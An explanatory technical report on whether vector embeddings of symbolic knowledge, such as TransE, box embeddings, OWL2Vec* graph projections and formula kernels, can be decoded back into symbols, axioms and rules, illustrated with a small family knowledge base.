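# Can vector embeddings of symbolic knowledge be decoded back into symbols and rules?

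## Symbolic knowledge, embeddings and what decoding means

Symbolic knowledge consists of discrete symbols that name individuals and categories, and statements that join those names. A family tree is a small example, and SNOMED CT, a vocabulary of clinical terms, is a very large one. Neural networks compute on lists of numbers, so they need this knowledge as vectors. An *embedding* is a map that assigns a vector, or a region of a vector space, to each symbol or expression. *Decoding* reverses this by computing a symbol, fact, axiom, rule or formula from its vector or region.

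The word "embedding" has a stricter meaning in mathematics than in machine learning. A mathematical embedding is injective (it never sends two different inputs to the same output) and structure-preserving (relations among the inputs also hold among the outputs). *Ontology Embedding* (Chen, Mashkova and colleagues, 2024) defines a machine-learning embedding as any learned mapping from the elements of one structure to the elements of another. It calls an embedding interpretable if both the symbols and the rules for composing them can be reconstructed from it. A mathematical embedding meets this condition by definition, but a learned one may meet it fully, partly or not at all, so this has to be proved or tested.

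### A family in description logic

Description logics are formal languages for this kind of knowledge, and they underpin OWL, the standard ontology language of the Web. They start from three sorts of name. In the example here the individuals are Ann, Bob and Cara, the concepts (sets of individuals) are Parent and Person, and the relations are hasChild, motherOf and fatherOf. Four facts use these names:

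- Parent(Ann): Ann is a Parent.
- hasChild(Ann, Bob): Ann has child Bob.
- motherOf(Ann, Bob): Ann is the mother of Bob.
- fatherOf(Bob, Cara): Bob is the father of Cara.

Two axioms, which are general statements about concepts or relations, complete the *knowledge base*:

- Parent ⊑ Person: every Parent is a Person.
- Parent ⊑ ∃hasChild.Person: every Parent has some child who is a Person.

Four symbols are enough for nearly everything that follows.

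| Symbol | Example | Read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| ⊑ (subsumption) | Parent ⊑ Person | every Parent is a Person |
| ⊓ (conjunction) | Parent ⊓ Person | whatever is both a Parent and a Person |
| ∃ (some) | ∃hasChild.Person | whatever has some child who is a Person |
| ∀ (only) | ∀hasChild.Person | whatever has only Persons as children |

The last one has a trap in it: anything with no children at all also belongs to ∀hasChild.Person.

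The *deductive closure* of a knowledge base is the set of everything that follows from it logically. Here it includes Person(Ann) and the statement that Ann has some child who is a Person. It does not include Person(Bob), because the child that the axiom guarantees Ann could be somebody without a name in the knowledge base. Nor does it follow that Bob is a Parent, although he is Cara's father, because no axiom here connects fatherOf with hasChild. Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks explain in *Description Logics* that a name has no intrinsic meaning and that a reasoner can use only what the axioms state about it. It also does not follow that Ann and Bob are different individuals, since most description logics allow two names for one thing. The closure can be infinite, because the language allows nested descriptions such as children who are Parents, children who have children who are Parents,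 and so on.

A *rule* is an if-then pattern over relations. "The mother of a father is a grandmother" becomes

$$\text{motherOf}(x,y) \wedge \text{fatherOf}(y,z) \rightarrow \text{grandmotherOf}(x,z).$$

Adding this rule, along with a fourth relation name, puts grandmotherOf(Ann, Cara) into the closure. Logically, a rule is another general axiom. This report names rules separately because embeddings usually store relations differently from concepts, so reading back a rule is a different task from reading back Parent ⊑ Person.

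### Four ways to make the vectors

The simplest method in wide use scores facts by a translation. In TransE, which Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, introduced in 2013, every individual and every relation gets one vector. A fact $r(h,t)$ is plausible to the degree that adding the relation's vector to the first individual lands near the second:

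$$f_r(h,t) = -\lVert \mathbf{h} + \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{t} \rVert .$$

The best possible score is zero. Training starts from random vectors and adjusts them to lower the loss

$$\sum \big[\gamma + \lVert \mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{t}\rVert - \lVert \mathbf{h}'+\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{t}'\rVert \big]_+ ,$$

where $(h,r,t)$ is a fact from the knowledge base, $(h',r,t')$ is a corrupted copy with one individual swapped for a random one, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values by zero. A pair stops contributing once the true fact beats its corrupted copy by the margin $\gamma$. So the loss is about comparisons. It does not ask for true facts to score exactly zero, or for all of them to score above some common line.

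That suits the usual purpose, *link prediction*, or ranking facts missing from a knowledge base by how plausible the embedding makes them. Bordes and colleagues wanted a tool to fill in collections like Freebase, which then held about 1.2 billion facts and was far from complete. To test their method, they removed one individual from a held-out fact, tried every individual in the gap, and recorded where the right one ranked. On an extract of Freebase with 14,951 individuals, the right answer ranked in the top ten 34.9% of the time, or 47.1% when other correct answers were removed from the list.

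Link prediction and decoding place conflicting demands on an embedding. An embedding that gave high scores only to the facts in its training set would be ideal for decoding but useless for predicting new facts. TransE is far from that ideal in practice. On a sample of 50,000 training facts, Bordes and colleagues report that it ranked the right entity in the top ten only 42.7% of the time, apparently with other correct answers left in the list. Some of those misses are unavoidable, because a query such as one for the citizens of a country can have more than ten correct answers. Still, taking the top of each ranking would not recover the training set. Nor can one generally use a cut-off instead. *Knowledge Base Embeddings* (Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is often difficult to fix a threshold for such scores in advance, which is why people use them to rank. Some models,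 which *Modelling Symbolic Knowledge using Neural Representations* (Schockaert and Gutiérrez-Basulto) calls fully expressive, can always separate facts from non-facts by a threshold, given enough dimensions, but TransE is not one of them.

TransE has no place for concepts or for axioms about them. *Region embeddings* do: individuals become points and concepts become regions. The commonest region is a box, the set of points between a lower corner $\mathbf{u}$ and an upper corner $\mathbf{v}$:

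$$\text{Box}(C) = \{\mathbf{x} \mid \mathbf{u} \le \mathbf{x} \le \mathbf{v}\}.$$

Parent(Ann) holds if Ann's point lies in the Parent box, and Parent ⊑ Person holds if the Parent box lies inside the Person box. ELBE, one of the methods Bourgaux and colleagues analyse, still represents relations as translations, so the box for ∃hasChild.Person is the Person box shifted backwards by the hasChild vector.

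The family fits on a number line, which is a box space with one dimension. Let Person be the interval from 0 to 10 and Parent the interval from 4 to 8. Put Ann at 6, Bob at 3 and Cara at −2. Let hasChild and motherOf both be −3, and fatherOf −5. All four facts hold, because Ann is inside Parent, 6 − 3 gives Bob's position, and 3 − 5 gives Cara's. Both axioms also hold, because Parent is inside Person and inside the interval for ∃hasChild.Person, which runs from 3 to 13. Training looks for such an arrangement by penalising points and boxes that are out of place. For several of these methods, there is a proof that, under certain conditions on the margin, a loss of exactly zero yields a geometry in which every axiom holds.

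Newer methods loosen the translation. In *BoxLitE*, Lourenço, Morgan and colleagues (2026) give each individual a position and a second vector, a "bump", that shifts the position of any individual it is paired with. Relations have their own boxes for the shifted points to fall into. The stated aim is to do link prediction and deductive reasoning in the same space.

The third way involves no training. *Vector-symbolic architectures* give each name a fixed random vector and combine the vectors by fixed operations. *Binding* (⊛) joins a role to its filler, and addition piles several bound pairs into one vector. With one vector for the role "mother" and another for the role "child", the fact motherOf(Ann, Bob) becomes

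$$\mathbf{t} = (\textbf{mother} \circledast \textbf{Ann}) + (\textbf{child} \circledast \textbf{Bob}).$$

*Unbinding* $\mathbf{t}$ with the mother vector gives back Ann's vector plus noise. In the common variant that Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products*, work with, the noise is strong enough that a further step is essential. That step, clean-up, compares the noisy vector $\mathbf{u}$ with every row of the *codebook* $V$, the stored table that pairs each name with its vector, and returns the row with the largest dot product:

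$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,(V\mathbf{u})_i .$$

This scheme is designed to be decoded, but decoding requires the codebook. Without it, even a noise-free copy of Ann's vector is a list of numbers that can't be matched to her name.

Lastly, a trained network can do the encoding. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models as Ontology Encoders*, first turn a logical expression into English, so that "∃isParentOf.Person" becomes "something that is parent of some person", and then run the phrase through a language model to get a point $\mathbf{x}_C$. For each axiom $C \sqsubseteq D$ they train on the loss

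$$\big[d(\mathbf{x}_C,\mathbf{x}_D) - d(\mathbf{x}_C,\mathbf{x}_{\text{neg}}) + \alpha\big]_+ + \big[\lVert\mathbf{x}_D\rVert - \lVert\mathbf{x}_C\rVert + \beta\big]_+ .$$

The first part pulls Parent closer to Person than to a random other concept. The second pulls the more general concept, Person, nearer to the centre of a curved (hyperbolic) space, which has plenty of room for trees. The network accepts any phrase, including ones for concepts that were not in its training data, so no finite table can list everything it might have encoded. Because it works from wording, its encodings are not guaranteed to preserve logical relationships. For example, if every Parent is a Person, then anyone who has a child who is a Parent has a child who is a Person, but the encodings of the two phrases may not reflect that. Yang and colleagues add a separate rotation and scaling for each relation to push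 the encodings towards preserving such implications.

### Five questions and four grades of answer

"Can it be decoded?" is at least five questions. For the family they are:

1. **Which name?** Given a vector, is it Ann's, Bob's or Cara's?
2. **Which facts?** Do the vectors settle that Ann is the mother of Bob and that Bob is not the mother of Ann?
3. **Which axioms?** Can one read off that every Parent is a Person, and that the converse is not in the knowledge base?
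4. **Which rules?** Do the vectors of motherOf, fatherOf and grandmotherOf reveal how the three relations fit together?
5. **Which exact formula?** Did this vector come from "Parent ⊓ Person" or from "Person ⊓ Parent"?

Decoding can also succeed in a stronger or weaker sense. Recovery is *exact* if the decoder returns the same symbol or expression that was encoded, as clean-up does when the closest row of the codebook is Ann's. Recovery is *up to logical equivalence* if the output must mean the same as the input but may be written differently, such as "Person ⊓ Parent" for "Parent ⊓ Person".

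Work on embedding whole formulas often aims at this weaker standard. Saveri and Bortolussi (2023), in *Towards Invertible Semantic-Preserving Embeddings of Logical Formulae*, start from embeddings that place formulas by meaning. The map from formulas to these embeddings has no inverse, so they train a network to approximate one. The decoder in *Bridging Logic and Learning* (2025) does the same for Signal Temporal Logic, a language for statements about how measurements change over time. Its output is often shorter and less nested than the original formula but has the same or a similar meaning. This makes it useful as a readable specification, though it often doesn't recover the original text.

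Sometimes a decoder can only return *a set of candidates*, such as "Bob or Cara", or the top ten of a link-prediction ranking. A small set can be very useful if it is certain to contain the right answer, but a top-ten list is not. *Approximate* recovery gives a single output that resembles the original by some measure. *Distilling Formal Logic into Neural Spaces* (2026) reports a decoder of this sort for Signal Temporal Logic. Its measure is the cosine similarity between two lists of numbers, which record how strongly the original and decoded formulas hold on a sample of signals (1 means the lists point the same way). The median was 0.8688, against 0.926 to 0.985 for an earlier decoder with much longer training. The two formulas therefore tend to behave alike on typical signals. However, a high cosine similarity does not guarantee that any particular consequence of the original survived,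 and one lost "not" can matter more than everything else in the formula.

The number line shows that an embedding can answer some of the five questions and fail others. Suppose Ann has a second child, and the knowledge base gains hasChild(Ann, Cara). With hasChild still a single translation, Ann's point plus −3 must now equal both Bob's point and Cara's, so Cara moves to 3. Every fact holds perfectly, but the name question no longer has a unique answer, because the point 3 decodes only to "Bob or Cara". The vector for fatherOf has also shrunk to zero, which makes everybody their own father. Symmetric relations cause the same collapse, which *Toward Understanding The Effect Of Loss function On Then Performance* (2019) lists among TransE's limitations: if $\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{t}+\mathbf{r}=\mathbf{h}$, then $\mathbf{r}$ is zero and the two individuals share a vector.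 A codebook of random vectors, by contrast, returns each name exactly but holds no information about who is whose mother until someone binds the vectors into a fact.

An embedding can also satisfy axioms that do not follow from the knowledge base. In the original arrangement, with Cara back at −2, both axioms of the family hold. But Ann is the mother of Bob and also has him as a child, so the translations for motherOf and hasChild must both equal the step from Ann to Bob. The line therefore also satisfies Parent ⊑ ∃motherOf.Person: every Parent, fathers included, is the mother of some Person. Bob's point lies in the Person interval too, although Person(Bob) does not follow from the knowledge base. Neither addition contradicts the knowledge base, and nothing on the line distinguishes them from the two real axioms. A strongly faithful embedding, in which only the logical consequences of the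 knowledge base hold, would exclude them.

Spurious rules can appear in the same way. If Ann happens to teach Cara the piano, the vector for "teaches" has to be −8, which equals motherOf plus fatherOf. Anyone reading rules off the line would then conclude that a father's mother always teaches his child.

Even perfect knowledge of the axioms would not be enough to recover the exact formula from its interval. Parent spans 4 to 8 and Person spans 0 to 10, so the interval for Parent ⊓ Person is their overlap, 4 to 8, the same as for Parent alone. The two expressions should share an interval, because every Parent is a Person and so both describe the same individuals.

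## Injectivity: when different axioms get different codes

A decoder can distinguish two axioms only if the encoder gave them different codes, which an injective encoder always does. Chen and colleagues rely on this property in their survey of ontology embedding, reasoning that if no two symbols share a code, each code corresponds to exactly one symbol. This is true, but the inverse may have little practical use.

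An encoder $e$ and a decoder $d$ give exact decoding if $d(e(a)) = a$ for every axiom $a$. If $e$ sends two different axioms to the same vector, no such $d$ exists, because it would have to return both axioms for that vector. If $e$ is injective, we can define $d(v)$ as the only axiom whose code is $v$. This definition covers only the *image* of $e$, which is the set of vectors that $e$ produces. On the original number line of the family, Ann is at 6, Bob at 3 and Cara at −2, so the inverse for names is defined at those three points but not at 2.9.

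Information can also be lost before decoding starts. A map is *total* if it gives every axiom a code and *partial* if it leaves some without one. No decoder can recover an axiom that has no code.

### Four ways to turn axioms into a graph

*From axioms over graphs to vectors, and back again* (Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf, 2023) applies these notions to methods that produce vectors in two steps. First, a *projection* $p$ turns each axiom of an ontology (a knowledge base made up largely of general axioms) into labelled edges between nodes. Then a graph embedding such as TransE turns the nodes and labels into vectors. The paper calls a projection *simple* if it turns every axiom into exactly one edge. If $p$ gives two axioms the same edges, no later step can distinguish them, even with a larger or better-trained graph embedding.

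They compare four kinds of projection:

| Projection | Total? | Injective? | Edges per axiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy | Only if every axiom has the form A ⊑ B, with A and B both names | Yes | One |
| OWL2Vec\* | No: it has no rule for negation, for example | No | One or more |
| Syntax tree in RDF | Yes, for the written axioms and for the deductive closure | Yes, apart from the arbitrary labels of blank nodes | Usually several |
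| Relational patterns (Onto2Graph) | Only with a pattern for every type of axiom | Depends on the patterns | Usually one |

The taxonomy projection keeps Parent ⊑ Person and drops the family's other axiom. RDF, the Web's standard format for data as labelled edges, keeps everything but needs extra nodes. *OWL2Vec\** (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from FoodOn, an ontology of foods, in which edamame derives from some plant. In RDF this takes four edges that meet at a *blank node*, a node with no name of its own. One edge makes edamame a subclass of the blank node, and the other three give the blank node its type (a restriction), its relation ("derives from") and its filler ("some values from" plant). OWL2Vec\* replaces these with a single edge from edamame to plant, labelled "derives from". The paper explains that blank nodes could add noise when a model learns which names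 go together, and acknowledges that the single edge does not keep the exact logical relationship.

Onto2Graph uses templates such as "every X is part of some Y". For this template, it runs a reasoner to find the pairs of concepts that fit and draws a "part of" edge between each pair. An edge can therefore represent a consequence that the ontology doesn't state explicitly. Each edge can be decoded to a single axiom only if no two templates produce the same edge.

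### One edge, many axioms

OWL2Vec\* turns the family's second axiom, Parent ⊑ ∃hasChild.Person, into the edge (Parent, hasChild, Person). It turns Parent ⊑ ∀hasChild.Person into the same edge, although neither axiom implies the other. Ann is a Parent and Bob is her child, so a decoder that replaced "some" with "only" would make Person(Bob) follow from the family's knowledge base, which it does not with the original axiom.

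An edge can have more than these two readings. The projection rules that Chen, Hu and colleagues list give the same edge to "at least $n$", "at most $n$" and "exactly $n$", whichever side of ⊑ the restriction is on. For example, "Whatever has some child who is a Person is a Parent" also becomes (Parent, hasChild, Person). Since $n$ can be any number, infinitely many axioms share the edge. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf score an axiom by projecting it and using the score of the resulting edge. All axioms that share an edge therefore get the same score, so decoding returns a set of candidates that the scores cannot rank.

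Conjunction causes another problem. OWL2Vec\* turns "every Parent has some child who is both a doctor and a lawyer" into two hasChild edges, one from Parent to Doctor and one from Parent to Lawyer. "Doctor or lawyer" gives the same two edges. So do the separate axioms "every Parent has some child who is a doctor" and "every Parent has some child who is a lawyer", which allow the children to be different. This last collision would remain even if the projection gave every single axiom its own set of edges, because a knowledge base is projected to the union of those sets, which doesn't record which edges came from the same axiom. Injectivity on single axioms is enough for a whole knowledge base if the projection is also simple, since each edge then stands for one axiom. RDF avoids the problem differently, by giving each restriction its own blank node that links its edges.

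The graph is only part of OWL2Vec\*. Chen and colleagues also write each axiom as a sentence that keeps the word "some", and train a word-embedding model on these sentences together with walks through the graph. The training data therefore includes the quantifier, but the model learns one vector per word or name from the contexts in which it appears, so "some" has the same vector in every axiom. The non-injectivity result and the experiments that follow concern only the graph, which the experiments embed with other methods.

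### The Gene Ontology and FoodOn experiments

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf first used the Gene Ontology, a large vocabulary for what genes do. They removed a random 10% of the axioms of one form, either C ⊑ D or C ⊑ ∃R.D, and had a reasoner compute the closures of the full and the reduced ontology. The test axioms were those in the full closure but not in the reduced one. For each, they ranked the correct D among all named concepts, leaving out other answers known to be correct. They trained embeddings on both versions of the ontology. The task is prediction when the embeddings are trained on the reduced version, but close to decoding when they are trained on the full version, because every test axiom then follows from the training axioms.

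The table gives the percentage of test axioms for which the right concept ranked in the top ten, with TransE as the graph embedding:

| Projection | C ⊑ D, full | C ⊑ D, reduced | C ⊑ ∃R.D, full | C ⊑ ∃R.D, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL2Vec\* | 10.03 | 9.55 | 21.60 | 21.17 |
| Onto2Graph | 0.85 | 1.35 | 14.26 | 13.19 |
| RDF | 2.85 | 2.82 | 3.51 | 0.21 |

These results are poor for decoding. Even the best method usually failed to rank an axiom in the top ten when the encoded ontology implied it. Removing the axioms also made little difference to OWL2Vec\*, which suggests its successes came more from general regularities in the ontology than from any record of particular axioms.

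RDF, the one projection here that is both total and injective, did much worse than OWL2Vec\*. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf attribute this to blank nodes. RDF turned the Gene Ontology into 709,409 edges, of which 12% were subclass edges, and many of those ran to or from a blank node. OWL2Vec\* produced 189,849 edges, and it also extracted useful subclass edges from complex definitions that Onto2Graph's patterns missed. However, the test did not penalize OWL2Vec\* for confusing "some" with "only", because all the candidates for a given axiom had the same quantifier.

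FoodOn has axioms of both kinds, so Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf used it to test injectivity directly. They removed 30% of the C ⊑ D and C ⊑ ∃R.D axioms to obtain test cases, then ranked each test axiom C ⊑ ∃R.D twice, once against "some" axioms alone and once against "some" and "only" axioms together, which doubles the number of candidates. For this test, Onto2Graph drew the same edge for both quantifiers, as OWL2Vec\* does. They also tried TransR, a relative of TransE that compares nodes in a separate space for each relation.

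| Projection and graph embedding | Mean rank, "some" only | Mean rank, both quantifiers | Ratio | In top 100, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWL2Vec\*, TransE | 8,362 | 16,732 | 2.00 | 8.43%, 5.25% |
| Onto2Graph, TransE | 7,333 | 14,676 | 2.00 | 1.67%, 0.91% |
| RDF, TransE | 8,418 | 16,606 | 1.97 | 1.34%, 0.74% |
| RDF, TransR | 13,283 | 14,330 | 1.08 | 0.61%, 0.08% |

The ratio measures how well a decoder distinguishes the quantifiers. It would be 1 if the decoder always ranked candidates with the wrong quantifier below the right answer, because the extra candidates would not change the mean rank. It would be 2 if the scores held no information about the quantifier. OWL2Vec\* and this version of Onto2Graph necessarily have a ratio of 2 because, by construction, they give both quantifiers the same score.

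The RDF projection is injective, and its graphs for the two axioms differ in one edge label, "some values from" against "all values from". But TransE learned similar vectors for the two labels, so the combination lost nearly as much information as a projection that is not injective. The training procedure may explain the similarity, because its corrupted copies of edges change a node and never the label, so nothing in the loss directly pushes the two labels apart.

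The ratio of 1.08 for TransR is weak evidence of injectivity. Every test axiom was a "some" axiom, because the reasoner that computed the closure does not derive "only" axioms. A scorer that ranked "some" above "only" for every concept would get a ratio of 1, even if its scores couldn't be used to tell which quantifier a particular axiom had. TransR also ranked hardly any right answers near the top, with or without the extra candidates. The result shows that the two labels can get distinguishable vectors, but showing that the quantifier of a given axiom can be decoded would require test axioms of both kinds.

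Onto2Graph loses information in a different way. It had the best mean rank in the first test but far fewer top-100 answers than OWL2Vec\*. Of its 40,448 edges for "some" axioms on FoodOn, 32,018 run from a concept to itself. TransE can fit such a loop exactly only if the relation's vector is zero, so the loops may well have pushed the vectors of the relations that the test depended on toward zero.

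### Numbering every knowledge base

Every finite knowledge base can be written as a text with its statements in alphabetical order. These texts can then be sorted by length, then alphabetically, and numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. Kurt Gödel numbered formulas and proofs in a similar spirit in 1931. The map from knowledge bases to numbers is total and injective and needs only one dimension, so it would be a perfect embedding of all symbolic knowledge if injectivity were the only requirement.

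Giving every set of facts its own number can make decoding very sensitive to error. In the family example, three individuals, two concepts and three relations allow 6 + 27 = 33 possible facts. Leaving the axioms aside, we can put these facts in a fixed order, write 1 for each fact that a knowledge base contains and 0 for each that it lacks, and read the digits from last to first as a binary number. This gives each of the $2^{33}$ sets of facts, about 8.6 billion, its own number. Number 4,294,967,295 contains the first 32 facts, and the next number contains only the 33rd, so an error of one part in four billion replaces everything the knowledge base states. The usual 32-bit floating-point format can't hold all these codes exactly, since it represents every whole number exactly only up to about 16.8 million.

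Keeping the 33 digits as 33 separate coordinates solves this, but it uses 33 dimensions. *Monotone and Separable Set Functions* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2025) proves that this many are necessary if the code $F$ must also show containment, meaning that $S \subseteq T$ exactly when $F(S) \le F(T)$ in every coordinate. Suppose such a code has $m$ coordinates. For each coordinate, choose the fact whose one-fact knowledge base has the highest value there, and let $T$ be the knowledge base of these facts, of which there are at most $m$. Because $T$ contains each chosen fact, its value in every coordinate is at least as high as that of any one-fact knowledge base. If $m$ is less than 33, some fact is missing from $T$, yet the code would imply that $T$ contains it. The code therefore needs at least 33 dimensions, although one is enough for injectivity alone.

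### Room for error

What the numbering lacks is space between codes relative to the errors that a decoder will meet. Let the *margin* $\delta$ be the smallest distance between the codes of two different knowledge bases. If a vector $v$ lies less than $\delta/2$ from the code of $a$, then for any other $b$

$$\lVert v - e(b)\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert e(a)-e(b)\rVert - \lVert v-e(a)\rVert \;>\; \delta - \tfrac{\delta}{2} \;=\; \tfrac{\delta}{2},$$

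so choosing the nearest code returns $a$. The numbering has a margin of 1, but only because its codes grow without limit. Squeeze infinitely many codes into a bounded region of a finite-dimensional space and they must crowd together somewhere, which brings the margin down to zero even if no two codes coincide.

Training can build a margin in. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2023), in *Lattice-based ALC ontology embeddings with saturation*, present CatE, which keeps ∃hasChild.Person and ∀hasChild.Person as separate nodes in a network of "is a kind of" links. It gives each node $A$ a vector $f(A)$ and measures how far a pair is from the right order by

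$$s(A,B) = \lVert \max(0,\, f(A)-f(B)) \rVert .$$

The loss adds up $s(A,B)$ for every link A ⊑ B in the network and $\max(0, \gamma - s(A,B'))$ for sampled pairs that are not linked. Suppose the samples cover every unlinked pair and the loss reaches zero. If $\gamma$ is positive, any unlinked pair must lie at least $\gamma$ apart, so two concepts can share a vector only if each is a kind of the other, which means they are equivalent. If $\gamma$ is zero, sending every concept to the same point also gives a loss of zero. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf included $\gamma = 0$ in the settings they searched, so a loss of zero would not by itself have shown that the concepts were distinguishable.

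A fixed margin protects only against small errors. To limit the damage from larger ones, codes should be farther apart when their knowledge bases differ in more facts. Suppose that knowledge bases differing in $k$ facts always have codes at least $ck$ apart, for some constant $c$. If an error moves a vector by $\varepsilon$, the nearest code lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the true one, so decoding gets at most $2\varepsilon/c$ facts wrong. With the 33 coordinates, and distance measured as the sum of the absolute differences, $c$ is 1, so an error of size 1 changes at most two facts, whereas with the binary numbering it can change all 33.

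Research on neural networks for sets and graphs has run into the same problem. *Fourier Sliced-Wasserstein Embedding for Multisets and Measures* (2025) distinguishes injectivity from how well the codes are separated. Its stronger, bi-Lipschitz condition bounds the distance between codes above and below by fixed multiples of the distance between inputs. This makes nearest-neighbour search, which a codebook decoder uses, meaningful. *Improving fine-grained expressivity of graph neural networks* (Sverdlov, 2026) still describes the standard results as establishing whether a network can distinguish two graphs, without controlling how far apart their codes stay.

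*On the Hölder Stability of Multiset and Graph Neural Networks* (Davidson and Dym, 2024) shows that injective networks can give different sets nearly identical codes. The networks apply a function to each member of a set and add up the results. For example, the distance between the sets $\{-\varepsilon, \varepsilon\}$ and $\{-2\varepsilon, 2\varepsilon\}$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$. Both sets sum to zero, so if the function is smooth, the first-order terms cancel and the codes differ by only about $\varepsilon^2$. Sets that differ by thousandths then get codes that differ by millionths. For sets with $n$ members, the worst-case difference between codes shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^n$. A network can therefore be mathematically injective and still produce identical codes for different sets on a computer that keeps a fixed number of digits. This gap between theory and practice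 also matters for the internal states of language models.

### Computing the inverse, and vectors that encode nothing

If an encoder has an inverse and is a program with exact outputs, brute-force search can always decode its vectors by encoding each possible knowledge base in turn until one matches. For the family's facts, this takes up to 8.6 billion attempts, and each additional possible fact doubles the number. The binary numbering needs no search, because its digits show directly which facts are present. Two encoders can therefore both be injective while one is easy to decode and the other is impractical. If there are infinitely many knowledge bases, the search also never stops on a vector that encodes none of them, however fast it runs.

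Noise, averaging and prediction often produce vectors that the encoder assigns to no axiom. Graphs have a similar problem. For example, a predicted edge from a blank node to Person, labelled "some values from", matches no axiom until other edges supply the subject and the relation. A decoder needs a rule for handling such vectors and incomplete graphs.

One approach is to build syntax rules into the decoder so that its outputs are well formed. *Grammar Variational Autoencoder* (Kusner, Paige and Hernández-Lobato, 2017) does this for molecules written as strings. Decoders that emit one character at a time often produced strings that described no molecule, so this decoder chooses grammar rules instead of characters. It keeps a stack of the parts still to be filled in and blocks every rule that does not fit the part on top. The output can still be incomplete if the decoder reaches its step limit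 before finishing, and the grammar does not include the rules of chemistry, so it would permit an oxygen atom with three bonds. The formula decoder of Saveri and Bortolussi also builds in syntax rules, and can produce an invalid formula only when it reaches its size limit.

A decoder that always produces well-formed output can hide its errors. It turns a point halfway between the codes of "some" and "only" into a grammatical axiom, and a reader cannot tell that the choice was a guess, whereas a garbled string would have been a warning. The decoder can instead return the nearest code only if it lies within $\delta/2$, and otherwise report that the vector encodes nothing. This catches errors that land in the empty space between codes, but not those large enough to land near a wrong code. It works best when most of the space is empty. The numbering of all knowledge bases leaves no empty space,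 because every positive whole number is the code of some knowledge base, so a decoder that rounds a misread number will always return a knowledge base.

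## Syntax and meaning: inversion up to logical equivalence

An injective encoder has to give "Parent ⊓ Person" and "Person ⊓ Parent" different codes. Many embeddings of logical formulae deliberately encode meaning instead, so formulae that behave alike get nearby vectors. Formulae with the same meaning get the same vector, so no decoder can invert such an embedding exactly.

### Why the wording is lost

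Compare "p and q" with "not (not p or not q)", where p and q are statements that can each be true (T) or false (F):

| p | q | p and q | not p or not q | not (not p or not q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | F | T |
| T | F | F | T | F |
| F | T | F | T | F |
| F | F | F | T | F |

The columns for "p and q" and "not (not p or not q)" are identical, so the two formulae are logically equivalent. Now suppose that an embedding depends only on meaning. In propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", the meaning of a formula $\varphi$ is its truth table $m(\varphi)$, so the embedding has the form $e(\varphi) = g(m(\varphi))$ for some function $g$. The argument then goes as follows:

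1. Equivalent formulae have the same truth table, so they have the same vector.
2. A decoder returns one formula per vector, so it gets the wording wrong for at least one of any two equivalent formulae.
3. Every formula has infinitely many equivalents, because we can keep putting "not not" in front of it. For each vector, the decoder can therefore be right about at most one of infinitely many wordings.
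4. If $g$ gives different truth tables different vectors, a decoder can still return one chosen formula for each meaning.

Recovery up to logical equivalence is therefore the best possible result.

When the vector preserves the whole truth table, recovering a logically equivalent formula is routine. Each row in which the original formula is true becomes a clause stating what holds in that row, and the clauses are joined with "or". The table for "p or q" gives "(p and q) or (p and not q) or (not p and q)", which is correct but clumsy. With five variables there can be 32 such clauses. Saveri and Bortolussi avoided such normal forms partly because they are large and partly because temporal logics, their eventual target, generally have no simple ones. The practical problem is to find a reasonably short formula, often from a vector that preserves the meaning only approximately.

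### Kernels and anchor formulae

A *kernel* measures how similar two objects are, and equals the dot product of two vectors that describe them. For propositional formulae, Saveri and Bortolussi score each row of the truth table 1 if the formula is true there and −1 if it is false. The kernel multiplies the scores of two formulae row by row and averages the products over all $2^n$ rows for $n$ variables:

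$$k(\varphi,\psi) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{\tau} \varphi(\tau)\,\psi(\tau).$$

If the formulae agree on a share $a$ of the rows, then $k = 2a - 1$. A $k$ of 1 means they are equivalent, and a $k$ of 0.8 means they agree on 90% of the rows.

To turn this into a vector, we fix a list of *anchor formulae* $\psi_1,\dots,\psi_D$ and record how similar the formula is to each:

$$e(\varphi) = \big(k(\varphi,\psi_1),\dots,k(\varphi,\psi_D)\big).$$

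Suppose the anchors are just p and q. The formula "p and q" agrees with p on three rows out of four, and likewise with q, so its vector is (0.5, 0.5). But "p or q" also agrees with each of them on three rows, so it has the same vector. Adding "p and q" as a third anchor separates the two formulas, with values of 1 and 0. Four anchors with linearly independent truth tables are enough for two variables, because the kernel values give four equations for the four unknown truth values. With poorly chosen anchors, step 4 of the argument fails, and even the meaning cannot be recovered.

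### Robustness: how far a signal is from breaking a rule

A formula of Signal Temporal Logic (STL) can be true or false of infinitely many possible signals (measurements over time), so it has no finite truth table. Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic*, built a kernel for it from *robustness*, a number that is positive if a signal satisfies the formula, negative if it violates it, and larger the further the signal is from the boundary. At a given time, the rules for the robustness $\rho$ are:

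- For "x ≥ c", robustness is x − c.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of the two values, and "or" the larger.
- "Eventually" takes the largest value over a time interval, and "always" the smallest.

One example is the requirement that a room reaches 25 degrees within ten minutes and stays at 22 or more for the whole hour. If the temperature peaks at 27 in the first ten minutes, the "eventually" part has robustness 2. If the lowest temperature in the hour is 23, the "always" part has robustness 1. The whole requirement has the smaller robustness, 1, so it would still hold if the temperature were up to one degree lower throughout.

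These rules give "A and B" and "not (not A or not B)" the same robustness on every signal, because $-\max(-a,-b) = \min(a,b)$. The equivalence argument therefore still applies, with robustness in place of the truth table. But robustness does distinguish some logically equivalent formulae. Adding "and (x ≥ 30 or not x ≥ 30)" to "x ≥ 22" never changes its truth value, but at 29 degrees the short version has robustness 7 and the long one has robustness 1, the distance from 29 to 30. An STL embedding built this way can therefore preserve some information about redundant wording, but not the difference between "A and B" and its rewritten form.

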